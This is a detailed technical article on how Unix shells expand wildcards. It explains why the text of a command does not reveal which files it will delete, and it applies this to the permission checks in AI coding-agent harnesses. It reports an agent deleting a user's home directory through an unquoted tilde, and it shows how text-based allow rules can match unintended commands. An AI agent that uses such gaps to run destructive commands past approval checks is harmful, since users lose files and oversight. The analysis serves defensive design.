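# Expanding Shell Wildcards to Predict Which Files a Command Will Affect

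## What happens to a wildcard before the program starts?

A shell is the program that reads commands on Unix and related systems, such as Linux and macOS, and starts the programs they name. It lets a user write one short word in place of many file names. In `rm *.log`, for example, `rm` is the program that deletes files, and `*.log` stands for the files whose names end in `.log`. The characters `*`, `?` and `[` are wildcards, and a word that contains an active wildcard is called a pattern, or glob. On Unix, the shell, not `rm`, finds the files that match the pattern. It replaces the pattern with their names, a step called expansion, and only then starts `rm`.

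The effect of such a command therefore depends on something its text doesn't include, the contents of a directory when the shell expands the wildcard. People typing commands have dealt with this for fifty years. It causes more trouble for a program that must decide from a command's text whether to let it run, and AI coding agents have made such programs common.

One small directory will serve for all the examples:

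```
a.log
b.log
notes.txt
.env
.cache.log
old/
    c.log
```

The two names that begin with a dot are dotfiles, which wildcards skip by default. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in a file named `.env`. The last entry, `old`, is a subdirectory with one file in it.

### From `rm *.log` to two names

Bash, the usual shell on Linux, comes from the free-software project GNU. GNU's *Shell Operation* describes how bash processes a line of input. Bash splits the line into words and operators, parses those into commands, performs its expansions, sets up any redirections of input and output, and runs the result. Given `rm *.log`, bash finds two words, `rm` and `*.log`, which form one simple command, meaning a single program call with its words and redirections.

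Bash then performs several kinds of expansion in a fixed order, which GNU's *Shell Expansions* lists. Braces come first, so `{a,b}.log` becomes `a.log` and `b.log` whether or not those files exist. Bash then replaces `~` with a home directory, fills in variables, arithmetic, and the output of nested commands, and splits the results at spaces. None of these steps changes `*.log`. Filename expansion comes next, and Bash removes quotation marks last.

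Bash expands variables before it expands wildcards, so a variable can contain a pattern. If `p` holds the text `*.log`, then `rm $p` deletes the same files as `rm *.log`, even though the command contains no asterisk. Bash also splits text into words before it expands wildcards, so a matching file name that contains a space reaches the program as one argument.

At the filename stage, according to GNU's *Filename Expansion*, bash scans each word for an unquoted `*`, `?` or `[` and treats a word that has one as a pattern. `*.log` doesn't name a directory, so bash tests each name in the current one. `a.log` and `b.log` match. `notes.txt`, `.env` and `old` don't end in `.log`. `.cache.log` does, but it starts with a dot, and a pattern has to include a leading dot explicitly to match it. Bash doesn't test `c.log` because that file is inside `old`, and the pattern doesn't require bash to look there.

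A shell needs permission to read a directory before it can match a wildcard against the files there. *Shell Command Language* (The Open Group, 2024), the shell chapter of the POSIX standard, specifies that a shell without this permission reports no error and continues as if nothing there had matched. Most Unix shells broadly follow POSIX, so the same pattern in the same directory can give different results for two user accounts.

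The shell then sorts the names alphabetically according to the system's language settings, comparing any ties byte by byte. The ordered list of names that one expansion produces is the match list, in this case `a.log`, `b.log`. Shell options, which are settings of the running shell, can change which names are in the list and their order.

The shell replaces the pattern with the match list, which completes the argument list, the separate words that a program receives when it starts. The Open Group defines passing this list to the program as equivalent to calling `execl()`, a system function that takes the program's location, the command's name, each argument in turn, and an end marker. So `rm` starts with three words, `rm`, `a.log` and `b.log`, exactly as if the user had typed `rm a.log b.log`. It does not receive the original pattern and cannot detect that the user typed one.

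The shell removes redirections from the command before starting the program. In `rm *.log 2> errors.log`, which sends error messages to a file, the shell expands the pattern before it opens `errors.log`. If that file did not already exist, the pattern does not match it, so `rm` does not delete it.

A command line may also hold several simple commands. The shell expands each one just before running it, and expands a command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeded. In `cd old && rm *.log`, the shell moves into the subdirectory `old` before it expands `*.log`, so the pattern matches `c.log` there instead of `a.log` and `b.log` in the original directory.

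### The wildcards, the slash and the quotation mark

The Linux man-pages' *glob(7)* defines the wildcards. An asterisk matches any string of characters, including an empty one. A question mark matches exactly one character. Square brackets match any one of the characters inside them, so `[ab]` matches an `a` or a `b`. A hyphen inside the brackets makes a range, as in `[0-9]`, and an exclamation mark at the front makes them match any one character not listed. According to GNU, Bash also accepts `^` in that position, though POSIX leaves its meaning unspecified.

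With bash's ordinary settings, the example directory gives these results:

| Pattern | Match list |
|---|---|
| `*` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `notes.txt`, `old` |
| `*.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` |
| `?.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` |
| `[ac].log` | `a.log` |
| `[!a].log` | `b.log` |
| `.*.log` | `.cache.log` |
| `*/*.log` | `old/c.log` |

The last row shows that a pattern needs its own slash to match files in a subdirectory. An asterisk "matches any string", but `*.log` does not match `old/c.log` because the shell never compares a pattern with a whole path. It compares each part between the slashes with the entries of a single directory, whose names cannot contain a slash, and it opens another directory only where the pattern has a slash. Putting the slash inside brackets does not get around this rule. The Open Group gives the example `a[b/c]d`, in which the slash breaks up the bracket expression, so the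 pattern matches only the literal path `a[b/c]d`, not `abd` or `a/d`.

Quotation marks make the asterisk in `rm "*.log"` an ordinary character. Bash skips the word at the filename stage, removes the quotation marks in its final step, and starts `rm` with the single argument `*.log`. In the example directory, `rm` then reports that no such file exists. A backslash before the asterisk has the same effect. Bash has to keep the quotation marks until the final step because they are its only sign of which characters are ordinary.

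A program may still interpret a quoted pattern itself. The search program `find` does its own matching, so people quote the pattern in `find . -name '*.log'` to keep the shell from expanding it first. `find` also searches subdirectories, so this command finds `c.log` inside `old`, which the shell's own expansion of `*.log` does not include.

### A separate program, and then no shell at all

In early Unix, the shell relied on a separate program, `/etc/glob`, to expand wildcards, and the word "glob" comes from its name. Ritchie and Thompson (1971), in *Manual of the Thompson Shell on Version 1*, describe a procedure very close to today's: search the directory, collect the names that match, sort them, and put the list in place of the argument. The only wildcards then were `*` and `?`, but brackets had been added by the time of the program's own manual page, *GLOB(VIII)* (1973). According to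 that page, the shell passed `glob` the command with its wildcards still in place, and `glob` expanded them and started the command. As a result, in 1971 a command with a wildcard worked only if its program was in the system directory `/bin`, which Ritchie and Thompson listed as a bug in `glob`.

McIlroy and Ritchie disagreed about why the shell left wildcards to a separate program. McIlroy (2017), in *origin of the name 'glob'*, recalled that the shell had no room for wildcards and that calling a second program was a clever way around this. Ritchie (1991), in *Glob*, had already rejected that explanation. He called the separation "an early experiment in modularization and tool-use" and noted that in the fifth edition of Unix the shell took up 4,992 bytes and `glob` 1,280. Those sizes come from a later edition than the 1971 one, so they do not quite prove what would have fitted at the start,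 but Ritchie is the better witness because he was one of the two people responsible for the shell. Stephen Bourne later built expansion into a new shell, released with the seventh edition, as OSnews recounts, and `/etc/glob` was no longer needed.

On Windows, the standard command shell instead passes the text as typed, and a program that wants file names has to find them itself. According to Microsoft's documentation, C programs by default leave `*` and `?` in the arguments unchanged unless the developer links in `setargv.obj` when building the program. Whether a pattern works can therefore depend on a line in a build script. Meier, a developer of the network analyser Wireshark, found that someone had disabled that line in 2005 after a problem with linking. Once the line was restored, `mergecap`, Wireshark's tool for joining recordings of network traffic, handled wildcards without trouble.

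A command's effect is easier to predict on Unix than on Windows, because one set of shell rules covers the unquoted patterns given to `rm`, `cp` and every other program. jmmv.dev (2020) makes a similar point about quoting, that a Unix user who understands one shell can pass any argument to any program. On Windows, the handling of patterns can differ from program to program, except under a Unix-style shell such as bash, which expands them as it does on other systems.

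### The text, the names and the agent

A check is a program that inspects a command before it runs and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. A check that uses only the text of `rm *.log` has the pattern `*.log` but not the names of the files it matches. The shell fills in those names from the directory before `rm` starts, so in a directory containing `a.log` and `b.log`, `rm` receives those two names. The text of the command would be the same if the directory held two hundred log files, or a single irreplaceable one.

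With AI agents, this old gap comes up every day. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model only writes the tool calls, and a separate program, the harness, executes them and usually contains the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines six widely used harnesses, all of which include a tool for running arbitrary shell commands, and notes that an agent may run hundreds of operations in a session with the user's own privileges. A person who approves `rm *.log` for an agent may never have seen the directory, whereas someone who types the command has often just listed it.

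Five of the six harnesses come with default rules for shell commands, from 10 rules in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code. Zhong and colleagues object that such filters classify the command's text and miss what the command does to files. In 52 of the 290 public reports they collected of agents misusing their access to files, a filter of this kind contributed to the problem. These 52 reports show that judging commands by their text fails in real use, but not how often wildcards in particular go wrong, because the category also includes every case where one program does another's work or a harmless-looking command has harmful arguments. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the cases involved permanent loss.

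In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not quote the character. The shell replaced it with the path of the user's home directory, and the command deleted that directory instead. A tilde is not a wildcard, and its expansion does not depend on which files exist, but the shell expands both after the agent has written the command and before `rm` receives its arguments.

A check's rules can also cause confusion, because many contain asterisks too. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents rules such as `Bash(rm *)`, which a user can set to allow matching commands, deny them or ask first. The asterisk in a rule matches any stretch of the command's text, including spaces, rather than file names. Under the documented matching, an allow rule of `Bash(rm *.log)` therefore matches `rm notes.txt a.log`, because the text begins with `rm` and ends with `.log`, even though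 the user who wrote the rule may have meant to permit deleting only log files.

Claude Code partly accounts for what a shell pattern might expand to. It runs `ls *.ts` without asking, because every option of `ls` only reads. But `find`, `sort`, `sed` and `git` have options that can write files or run other programs. In the mode where a person approves actions, Claude Code asks before running these commands with an unquoted pattern, even if the command would otherwise count as read-only. Anthropic says this is because the pattern could expand to an option such as `-delete`. A file can have that name, and file names and options look alike in an argument list.

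## Which files does the same pattern match under different settings?

The match lists so far came from bash with its default settings. Under other settings, the same pattern can match different files in the same directory. In the example directory, `*` matches four names by default and six with the `dotglob` shell option on. One of the two extra names is `.env`.

This table compares bash 5.2 or later with its default settings, the same bash with one option turned on, and zsh, the default shell on macOS. It does not cover the order of the names.

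| Pattern | bash, defaults | bash, `dotglob` on | bash, `globstar` on | zsh, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `notes.txt`, `old` | the same four, `.env`, `.cache.log` | as in defaults | as in bash defaults |
| `*.log` | `a.log`, `b.log` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `.cache.log` | as in defaults | as in bash defaults |
| `.*` | `.env`, `.cache.log` | as in defaults | as in defaults | as in bash defaults |
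| `**` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `notes.txt`, `old` | the same four, `.env`, `.cache.log` | the default four, `old/c.log` | as in bash defaults |
| `**/*.log` | `old/c.log` | `old/c.log` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `old/c.log` | `a.log`, `b.log`, `old/c.log` |

### Dotfiles and subdirectories

In bash, `shopt -s <option>` turns an option on, and `shopt -u <option>` turns it off. Most of these options, including `dotglob` and `globstar`, are off by default, according to GNU's *The Shopt Builtin*.

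`dotglob` lets a pattern such as `*` match filenames that begin with a dot. Under the defaults, `rm *` deletes `a.log`, `b.log` and `notes.txt`, and reports an error for the directory `old`, because `rm` needs the option `-r` to remove a directory. With `dotglob` on, it also deletes `.env` and `.cache.log`. The statement in the Linux man-pages that `rm *` will not remove `.profile`, a file of login settings, is true only while `dotglob` is off.

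With `globstar` on, a `**` that fills a whole part of a path matches zero or more directories, at any depth. Because it can match zero directories, `**/*.log` includes `a.log` and `b.log`, which are in no subdirectory. Without the option, `**` means the same as `*`, so `**/*.log` is equivalent to `*/*.log` and matches only files exactly one directory down. The option is off by default in bash, so `rm **/*.log` deletes `c.log` but leaves `a.log` and `b.log`, even though it looks more thorough than `rm *.log`.

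A final `**` matches files and directories, and `**/` matches only directories. The asterisks search subdirectories only when they stand alone between slashes, so Bash Hackers Wiki's *Pathname expansion (globbing)* warns that `**.c` does not search them. In the example directory, `**.log` matches only `a.log` and `b.log`, even with `globstar` on.

With both options on, `**/*.log` matches `.cache.log` as well as the other three files, and bash also searches directories whose names begin with a dot. In a software project these usually include `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history.

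### Case, exceptions and GLOBIGNORE

With `nocaseglob` on, bash ignores case when it matches file names, so `*.LOG` matches `a.log` and `b.log`. By default, the pattern matches nothing here. The similarly named `nocasematch` affects text comparisons inside scripts and doesn't change which files a pattern matches.

`extglob` adds five operators, each followed by a parenthesized list of patterns separated by `|`. GNU defines `@(...)` as matching one of the listed patterns, `?(...)` zero or one, `*(...)` zero or more, `+(...)` one or more, and `!(...)` anything except them. So `!(*.log)` matches `notes.txt` and `old`, and also `.env` if `dotglob` is on. The pattern in `rm !(*.log)` describes the files to keep, so a person approving the command has to work out which files it will delete.

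Without `extglob`, bash treats the parentheses as ordinary shell syntax, and `rm !(*.log)` stops with an error. The option must be on before bash parses the line, so `shopt -s extglob; rm !(*.log)` also fails when typed as one line. `dotglob` can be set on the same line because bash expands each simple command just before running it, so `shopt -s dotglob; rm *` deletes files according to the new setting.

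`set -f` turns on the `noglob` option, which disables filename expansion. If the user then runs `rm *`, `rm` receives the single argument `*`, as if it had been quoted.

`GLOBIGNORE` holds a colon-separated list of patterns, and Bash removes any name that matches one of them from the list of matches. Setting it to any non-empty value also turns on `dotglob`, according to GNU's documentation, so `*` matches hidden files too. If a user sets `GLOBIGNORE=notes.txt` to protect that file, `rm *` spares `notes.txt` but deletes `.env`.

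GNU's remedy is to add `.*` to the list, as in `GLOBIGNORE=notes.txt:.*`. This hides dotfiles from `*` again, but it doesn't fully restore the defaults, because bash also removes dotfiles from the results of patterns that start with a dot, such as `.*.log`. Unsetting `GLOBIGNORE` turns `dotglob` off, even if the user had turned it on separately.

### When `.*` reached the parent directory

Every Unix directory has an entry named `.` for itself and one named `..` for its parent. Both names begin with a dot, and bash versions before 5.2 matched them with `.*`. In the example directory, those versions expanded `.*` to `.`, `..`, `.cache.log` and `.env`. If a program works recursively, processing a directory and everything below it, the argument `..` makes it also process the parent directory and all its other subdirectories.

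Blake (2008), in *chown and bash trashed part of system*, answered a user who had run `sudo chown -R vincent:vincent .*`, intending to change some dotfiles. `chown` changes the owner of files, `-R` makes it recursive, and `sudo` runs it with administrator rights. `chown` instead went up to the parent directory, `home`, and then down into all its subdirectories.

Someone made the same mistake with `chown -R test:test /home/test/.*` and stopped the command when they noticed it was taking more than a few seconds. Proulx (2016) explained in *How to safely work on files/dirs with* that the command was by then working through all of `/home`.

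In a third case, from Debian's *I do a Big permission mistake*, an administrator in `/home` ran `chmod -R o+r .*` to change permissions recursively. The pattern matched `..`, which in `/home` is the root directory, so the command could reach every directory on the system. The person who replied thought it would get there by following the `..` in each higher directory, but recursive programs skip those entries. They recommended `.??*`, which requires at least two characters after the dot. This pattern avoids `.` and `..` but also misses a file named `.a`.

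As a separate safeguard, *rm(1p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual requires `rm` to report an error for any argument whose last part is `.` or `..` and skip that argument. The manual gives `rm -r .*` as an example of the accidents this prevents. `rm` still processes the other arguments, so in an older bash that command reports errors for `.` and `..` and then deletes `.env` and `.cache.log`.

In *Why were Gnu coding standards violated in favor of posix*, Eggert (2017) traces the wording to the first POSIX standard for `rm`, from 1992. In the seventh edition of Unix, `rm -r ..` already behaved this way, but `rm -r .` deleted everything in the current directory without reporting an error.

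Bash 5.2 added an option, `globskipdots`, that stops every pattern from matching `.` or `..`. It is on by default, and because it works in the shell, it protects `chown` and `chmod` as well. In *app-shells/bash*, a bug report to the Linux distribution Gentoo, kfm (2023) compared two versions in an empty directory. The pattern `.?` became `..` in bash 5.1.16, but in 5.2.15 it matched nothing and stayed as `.?`. Setting `BASH_COMPAT`, a variable that requests the behaviour of an older bash, did not restore the old result.

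kfm objected that the change breaks both backward compatibility and the standard's matching rules. A similar complaint had come up before the release, about bash's POSIX mode, in which the shell follows the standard more strictly. Ramey (2022), in *globskipdots is not disabled by default In POSIX mode*, replied as bash's maintainer that he would leave the option on there too. That seems the right choice, since few people who write `.*` want the parent directory and the cost of including it can be very high.

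A recent version of bash doesn't guarantee the new behaviour, though. Gentoo changed its package manager to turn `globskipdots` off for build scripts written for older versions of bash.

In older versions of bash, patterns other than `.*` could also match `.` and `..`. Platiel (2021), in *!(.pattern) can match . and .. if dotglob is enabled*, found that `!(.foo)` matched both names in bash 5.1 when `dotglob` and `extglob` were on. According to the documentation, a pattern had to match those names explicitly, which an "anything except" pattern cannot do.

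### Letter ranges, sort order and file systems

A range such as `[a-z]` can match capital letters as well as small ones, depending on the locale, which is the system's settings for language and region. A range covers the characters that sort between its two ends. In the C locale, which uses the traditional computer ordering, `[a-d]` matches `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. Many other locales use dictionary order, which puts capital and small letters side by side. In an example from GNU, `[a-d]` in such a locale might match `a`, `B`, `b`, `C`, `c`, `D` and `d`.

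Suppose the example directory also held `Archive.log` and `Backup.log`. In the C locale, `[a-d]*.log` would match neither. Under the dictionary order in GNU's example, the pattern would match `Backup.log` but not `Archive.log`, because `A` sorts just before `a`.

Bash's `globasciiranges` option makes ranges follow the C order in every locale. Bash Hackers Wiki dates the option to version 4.3 and lists it as on by default, although whoever compiles bash can change the default. GNU's list of options doesn't mark it as on. Running `shopt globasciiranges` shows whether it is on in a particular shell. The Linux man-pages recommend writing `[[:lower:]]` to match lowercase letters, which also covers the three letters after `z` in the Danish alphabet.

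The locale also determines the order of the matches, and for some programs the order affects which file is changed. Given two files, `cp` copies the first over the second. In a directory that contains only `a.log` and `B.log`, `cp *.log` becomes `cp B.log a.log` in the C locale, which puts capitals first, and overwrites `a.log`. In a locale that uses dictionary order, it becomes `cp a.log B.log` and overwrites `B.log`.

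Bash 5.3 made the order a setting in its own right, through a variable called `GLOBSORT`. OMG! Ubuntu (2025) reported the release in July 2025. The manual page, in Void Linux's *bash*, lists these values:

| `GLOBSORT` value | Order of the match list |
|---|---|
| unset, empty or invalid | by name, according to the locale |
| `name` | by name |
| `numeric` | names made only of digits by their value, then the rest by name |
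| `size`, `blocks` | by file size, or by number of disk blocks |
| `mtime`, `atime`, `ctime` | by time of last modification, last access, or last change to the file's record on disk |
| `nosort` | as the file system returns them |

A minus sign in front of any `GLOBSORT` value except `nosort` reverses the sort order. Bash sorts files that tie on size or time by name. With `GLOBSORT=-mtime`, which puts the newest file first, `cp *.log` in a directory with two logs copies the newer one over the older. Editing the older log before running the command reverses the direction of the copy, even though the filenames are the same.

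As of October 2025, no released version of Debian included bash 5.3, according to a message in Debian's *The ls command* (2025). Before 5.3, only the locale controlled the order of the matched files.

Matches also depend on the file system. Mac file systems normally treat `a.log` and `A.LOG` as the same file, so `rm A.LOG` deletes `a.log`. `rm *.LOG` does not delete it unless `nocaseglob` is on, because bash otherwise compares the pattern with the stored name case-sensitively. Bash passes the parts of a path without wildcards straight to the file system, so on such a Mac it opens the directory `old` for `OLD/*.log` and produces the name `OLD/c.log`.

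The corresponding setting in zsh is `CASE_GLOB`. When it is off, matching ignores case, and unlike bash, zsh normally does so even in parts of the path without a wildcard, so `OLD/*.log` finds `old/c.log` even on a case-sensitive file system. The `CASE_PATHS` option limits this to the parts that contain wildcards. It has no effect where the file system ignores case, according to Arch Linux's *ZSHOPTIONS(1)*, a copy of zsh's manual page on options.

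### One command on two machines

Arch Linux's *ZSHEXPN(1)* manual page describes zsh's `**/` as a recursive search that needs no option, and states that no pattern matches `.` or `..`. Zsh's `GLOB_DOTS` option serves the same purpose as bash's `dotglob`.

If `p` contains `*.log`, bash expands the wildcard when it runs `rm $p`, but zsh passes `*.log` to `rm` unchanged. This is because `GLOB_SUBST`, the zsh option that makes wildcards in variables active, is off by default unless zsh is imitating another shell.

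Zsh also lets a pattern end with qualifiers in parentheses, which select files by more than their names. `*(D)` includes dotfiles for that one pattern, `*(.)` matches only ordinary files, and `*.log(om[1])` matches only the most recently modified log. In bash with `extglob` on, `*(D)` matches only names made of zero or more capital `D`s, so no file in the example directory matches.

Two of the qualifiers do more than select files. The `P` qualifier inserts extra words, so `*(P:-f:)` puts the option `-f` before every file name. The `e` qualifier runs shell code for each file and can replace its name. In the manual's example, a directory contains one file, `lonely`, and the pattern produces `lonely1` and `lonely2`, neither of which exists. Expanding a pattern in zsh can therefore run commands before the program named on the command line starts.

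These differences often occur on a single Mac. Apple made zsh the default shell in 2019 but still supplies bash 3.2, released in 2006, which runs scripts that begin with `#!/bin/bash`. That version lacks `globstar`, which was added in bash 4.0, according to Bash Hackers Wiki. In the example directory, typing `rm **/*.log` at the Mac's default zsh prompt deletes all three visible logs. The same line in a `#!/bin/bash` script on that Mac deletes only `old/c.log`, as it does in default bash on Linux.

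Adding `shopt -s globstar` to the script fixes this on Linux. The old bash on the Mac doesn't have that option, so it prints an error message. Unless the script is set to stop on errors, bash then runs the `rm` command with `**` still meaning `*`.

Settings can also differ between two bash shells on one machine. According to the manual page in Void Linux, an interactive bash normally reads the user's startup file, `~/.bashrc`, but a bash running a script does not. If a user turns on `dotglob` in that file, `echo *` prints six names in the terminal but four in a script run in the same directory. Any prediction therefore depends on which of these shells an agent's harness starts and how a check could find out its settings.

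The old bash on a Mac also lacks `globskipdots`, so `.*` matches `..` there. In zsh, `chmod -R go-r .*`, which stops other users from reading files, changes `.env` and `.cache.log` in the example directory. In a bash script on the same Mac, it also changes the parent directory and everything below it.

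## What does a command do when a pattern matches nothing, one file or many?

Another group of settings controls what the shell does when a pattern matches no files. Suppose an agent runs `rm *.tmp` in the example directory, and the directory contains no `.tmp` files. By default, bash leaves an unmatched pattern unchanged, so `rm` receives the literal string `*.tmp` and reports that no such file exists.

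Two shell options change what bash does with an unmatched pattern. With `nullglob` on, bash removes the pattern, so `rm` starts with no file names. With `failglob` on, bash prints an error and doesn't start `rm`. If both are on, `failglob` takes precedence, according to Ramey (2013) in *Re: Failglob issues*.

None of these outcomes deletes anything, but the choice matters more for other commands:

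| Command | bash, defaults, and sh | bash, `nullglob` on | bash, `failglob` on, and zsh, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm *.tmp` | `rm` reports that `*.tmp` doesn't exist | `rm` reports that it has no file names | the shell reports an error and doesn't start `rm` |
| `rm -f *.tmp` | succeeds without a message | succeeds without a message | the shell reports an error and doesn't start `rm` |
| `cat *.tmp` | `cat` reports that `*.tmp` doesn't exist | `cat` reads standard input | the shell reports an error and doesn't start `cat` |
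| `ls *.tmp` | `ls` reports that `*.tmp` doesn't exist | `ls` lists the whole directory | the shell reports an error and doesn't start `ls` |
| `for f in *.tmp; do cat "$f"; done` | runs `cat` once, on `*.tmp` | runs `cat` zero times | the shell reports an error and skips the loop |

The `-f` option makes `rm` ignore missing files. An agent that runs `rm -f *.tmp` in bash with default settings gets the same empty output whether the command deleted forty files or none.

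`cat`, which prints files, reads standard input when it is given no file names, usually from the keyboard or another program's output. Many old Unix commands do the same. O'Reilly's *Expanding to nothing* uses this behavior to explain bash's default: an error about a missing `*.tmp` is more useful than a program that silently waits for someone to type. With `nullglob` on, `cat *.tmp` can leave an agent waiting until its harness stops the command.

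In zsh, the behaviour in the table comes from the `NOMATCH` option, which is on by default. Turning it off makes zsh pass the pattern through, as bash does. The `(N)` qualifier in `*.tmp(N)` does the same as `nullglob`, but only for that pattern. The fish shell has also cancelled commands with unmatched patterns since version 2.3, according to the Stack Exchange discussion *why is nullglob not default*. The exception is `for` loops, which fish runs zero times without an error. Plain `sh` has no equivalent of `nullglob` or `failglob`, and POSIX requires it to leave an unmatched pattern unchanged.

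Unix users were already arguing about the right behaviour in 1981. *shell globbing* (cbosgd!mark, 1981) contrasts the Bourne shell, which passed unmatched patterns to the program, with csh, which cancelled the command unless the user had set `nonomatch`. POSIX later adopted the Bourne shell's rule. The Stack Exchange discussion calls cancelling the more sensible default and notes that the earliest Unix shells did it too. Cancelling seems right for commands that delete or overwrite files, because an unmatched pattern often means the command is running in the wrong directory.

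### When the program receives the pattern itself

Bash's default of passing an unmatched pattern to the program unchanged is safe only if the program does nothing with a name that doesn't exist. A note on the website of Datasette, a tool for exploring databases, describes someone running `datasette content.db *.db --create` in an empty directory. The `--create` option creates any missing database file, so the command created a file named `*.db`. Running `rm *.db` to remove it would delete every visible database in the directory. To delete only that file, the name needs quotation marks, as in `rm '*.db'`.

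Git, like `find`, can match patterns itself. If the current directory has no `.tmp` files when someone runs `git rm *.tmp`, the shell passes `*.tmp` to Git unchanged, and Git deletes every matching file it tracks in subdirectories. If the current directory contains one tracked `.tmp` file, the shell replaces the pattern with that file's name, and Git deletes only that file. A safety check that lets the command run because the current directory has no matches could therefore allow the more destructive outcome.

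A command can also contain several patterns, only some of which match. Yoo, in *graceful degradation for globbing on terminal*, ran `mv *.jpg *.png folder1 && blahblah` in a directory without JPEG files. `mv` reported that it couldn't find `*.jpg`, and the command after `&&` did not run. Yoo wrote that the PNG files had stayed where they were, but GNU's `mv` normally moves the files it can find and then exits with an error. An agent therefore can't conclude from the error message alone that nothing moved. In zsh, or in bash with `failglob` on, the shell would not have started `mv`, so the PNG files would have stayed in place.

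### One unmatched pattern can cancel a whole line

GNU's documentation states that with `failglob` on, bash doesn't execute the command whose pattern failed. In practice, bash skips more than that. Rittner, in *next commands in line get not executed after failglob triggers*, ran these lines:

```
shopt -s failglob;
ls -l /non-existent/*; echo A;
echo B
```

Bash printed the error and `B`, but not `A`. Wooledge (*Re: failglob handling*, 2018) tested this separately and found that an unmatched pattern "takes out the entire LINE of commands". Bash then continues with the next line, unless the script has used `set -e` to make bash exit when a command fails.

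A semicolon and a line break usually mean the same thing in a shell script, but with bash's `failglob` option on, the choice between them can determine which files are deleted. Suppose an agent wants to empty a build directory and runs `cd build-*; rm *` in the example directory, which has no entry starting with `build-`. By default, `cd` fails, the shell stays where it is, and `rm` deletes `a.log`, `b.log` and `notes.txt`. With `failglob` on, bash skips the whole line and deletes nothing. But if the agent puts `rm *` on the next line, bash skips only the `cd`, and `rm` deletes the three files.

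Joining the commands with `&&` prevents the deletion under the default settings, because `cd` fails. It doesn't help when `nullglob` is on, because Bash removes `build-*` from the command, and `cd` without an argument succeeds and goes to the user's home directory. `rm *` then deletes the visible files there.

When a pattern given to `cd` matches both `build-1` and `build-2`, recent versions of bash report too many arguments and stay in the current directory. The older bash that comes with macOS enters `build-1` and ignores the second name.

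Zsh goes further than `failglob`. An unmatched pattern cancels the rest of the line at a prompt, but in a script it normally ends the whole script. The usual ways of ignoring an error don't help. In `rm *.tmp 2>/dev/null || true`, `2>/dev/null` hides error messages from `rm`, and `|| true` makes the line succeed even if `rm` fails. But zsh raises the error before it sets up the redirection, so the message still appears and `true` never runs. An agent that learned this idiom from bash scripts may find that on a Mac the commands after it did not run either.

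### `rm $(ls *.tmp)` with `nullglob` on

The remedy in the Datasette note is `shopt -s nullglob`, which suits that command, but the option stays on for the rest of the session and affects every later command.

One of the worst cases is `rm $(ls *.tmp)`. The `$(...)` is a command substitution: bash runs the command inside it and puts the output in its place. If there are `.tmp` files with simple names, the result is the same as for `rm *.tmp`. With `nullglob` on and no `.tmp` file in the example directory, bash does the following:

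1. It starts a copy of itself to run `ls *.tmp`. The copy has `nullglob` on too.
2. The copy finds no match for `*.tmp`, removes the word, and runs `ls` with no arguments.
3. `ls` lists the current directory: `a.log`, `b.log`, `notes.txt` and `old`.
4. The original shell splits this output into four words and puts them after `rm`.
5. `rm` deletes the three files and reports an error for the directory `old`.

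The command was meant to delete temporary files, but there were none, and it deleted every visible file instead. With `rm -r`, it would also have deleted `old` and the file inside it. `.env` and `.cache.log` survived because `ls` leaves out dotfiles by default. If the inner command were `ls -A`, which includes them, `rm` would delete them too.

Under the default settings, the same command is harmless. `ls` receives the literal `*.tmp`, reports an error and lists no files, so `rm` receives no file names. With `failglob` on, the inner shell stops before running `ls`, and `rm` again has nothing to delete.

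A check that expands `*.tmp` correctly finds no matches for this command and may wrongly report that there is nothing to delete. To predict the effect, the check has to account for the fact that `nullglob` is on, that `ls` without arguments lists the current directory, and that `rm` receives that list as its arguments.

The command is risky even when files do match, because bash splits the output of `ls` at spaces. If the only `.tmp` file is called `b.log copy.tmp`, `rm` receives the names `b.log` and `copy.tmp` and deletes the wrong file. ShellCheck, a tool that finds likely mistakes in shell scripts, advises against the similar command `rm $(ls | grep -v '\.c$')` and suggests a pattern instead. Here `rm -- *.tmp` is enough. The `--` stops `rm` from reading a file name as an option, and if `nullglob` removes the pattern, `rm` reports that it has no file names.

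Other programs process everything when given no file names. `git clean -f *.tmp` deletes matching files that Git doesn't track. If `nullglob` removes the pattern, the command becomes `git clean -f`, which deletes all untracked files in the current directory and in subdirectories that contain tracked files, except those Git has been told to ignore.

In *Set bash's shell option nullglob by default?*, Rakus (2012) raised the idea of turning on `nullglob` for all Fedora Linux users. Tomas Mraz objected that this could break scripts in surprising ways, and thought `failglob` would be a better choice if the default had to change. Rakus replied that `failglob` was less useful than it looked, because a loop over an empty directory would print an error. Both points are sound, so it seems best to turn `nullglob` on only for loops and turn it off again afterwards.

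### Two logs, three logs and a directory

When a pattern does match, the number of matches can change what the command does. `mv` treats its last argument as the destination. If a user runs `mv *.log` and forgets to name one, the last match takes that role:

| Matches for `*.log` | Result of `mv *.log` |
|---|---|
| `a.log` | error, because there is no destination |
| `a.log`, `b.log` | renames `a.log` to `b.log`, and the old `b.log` is lost |
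| `a.log`, `b.log`, `d.log` | error, because `d.log` is not a directory |
| `a.log`, `b.log` and a directory named `z.log` | moves both files into `z.log` |

The example directory has two visible logs, so `mv *.log` overwrites one with the other, normally without a message. `cp *.log` does the same. A third log would have prevented the overwrite in both cases.

`mv *` in the same directory expands to `mv a.log b.log notes.txt old`. The last name is a directory, so `mv` moves the three files into it. If someone adds a file called `todo.txt`, that name comes last, and the command fails without moving anything.

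With `nullglob` on, a pattern that matches nothing can make `cp` overwrite a file instead of stopping with an error. In a directory with `a.log`, `b.log`, and no `.tmp` files, `cp *.tmp *.log` by default gives `cp` the names `*.tmp`, `a.log`, and `b.log`, and `cp` stops because `b.log` isn't a directory. With `nullglob` on, bash removes `*.tmp`, so the command becomes `cp a.log b.log` and overwrites `b.log`.

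A command can also overwrite the first match. In `tar -cf *.log`, the option `-f` takes the next word as the name of the archive to create. If the pattern matches `a.log` and `b.log`, `tar` replaces `a.log` with an archive that contains `b.log`.

When `*.log` matches `a.log` and `b.log`, their names alone aren't enough to predict which file will be lost after `mv *.log`. The result also depends on how many matches there are, whether the last one is a directory, and their order, which the sorting settings determine.

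Some safeguards also depend on how many files match. With the option `-I`, GNU `rm` prompts once for confirmation before deleting more than three files, so if `*.log` matches only two files, `rm -I *.log` deletes them without prompting.

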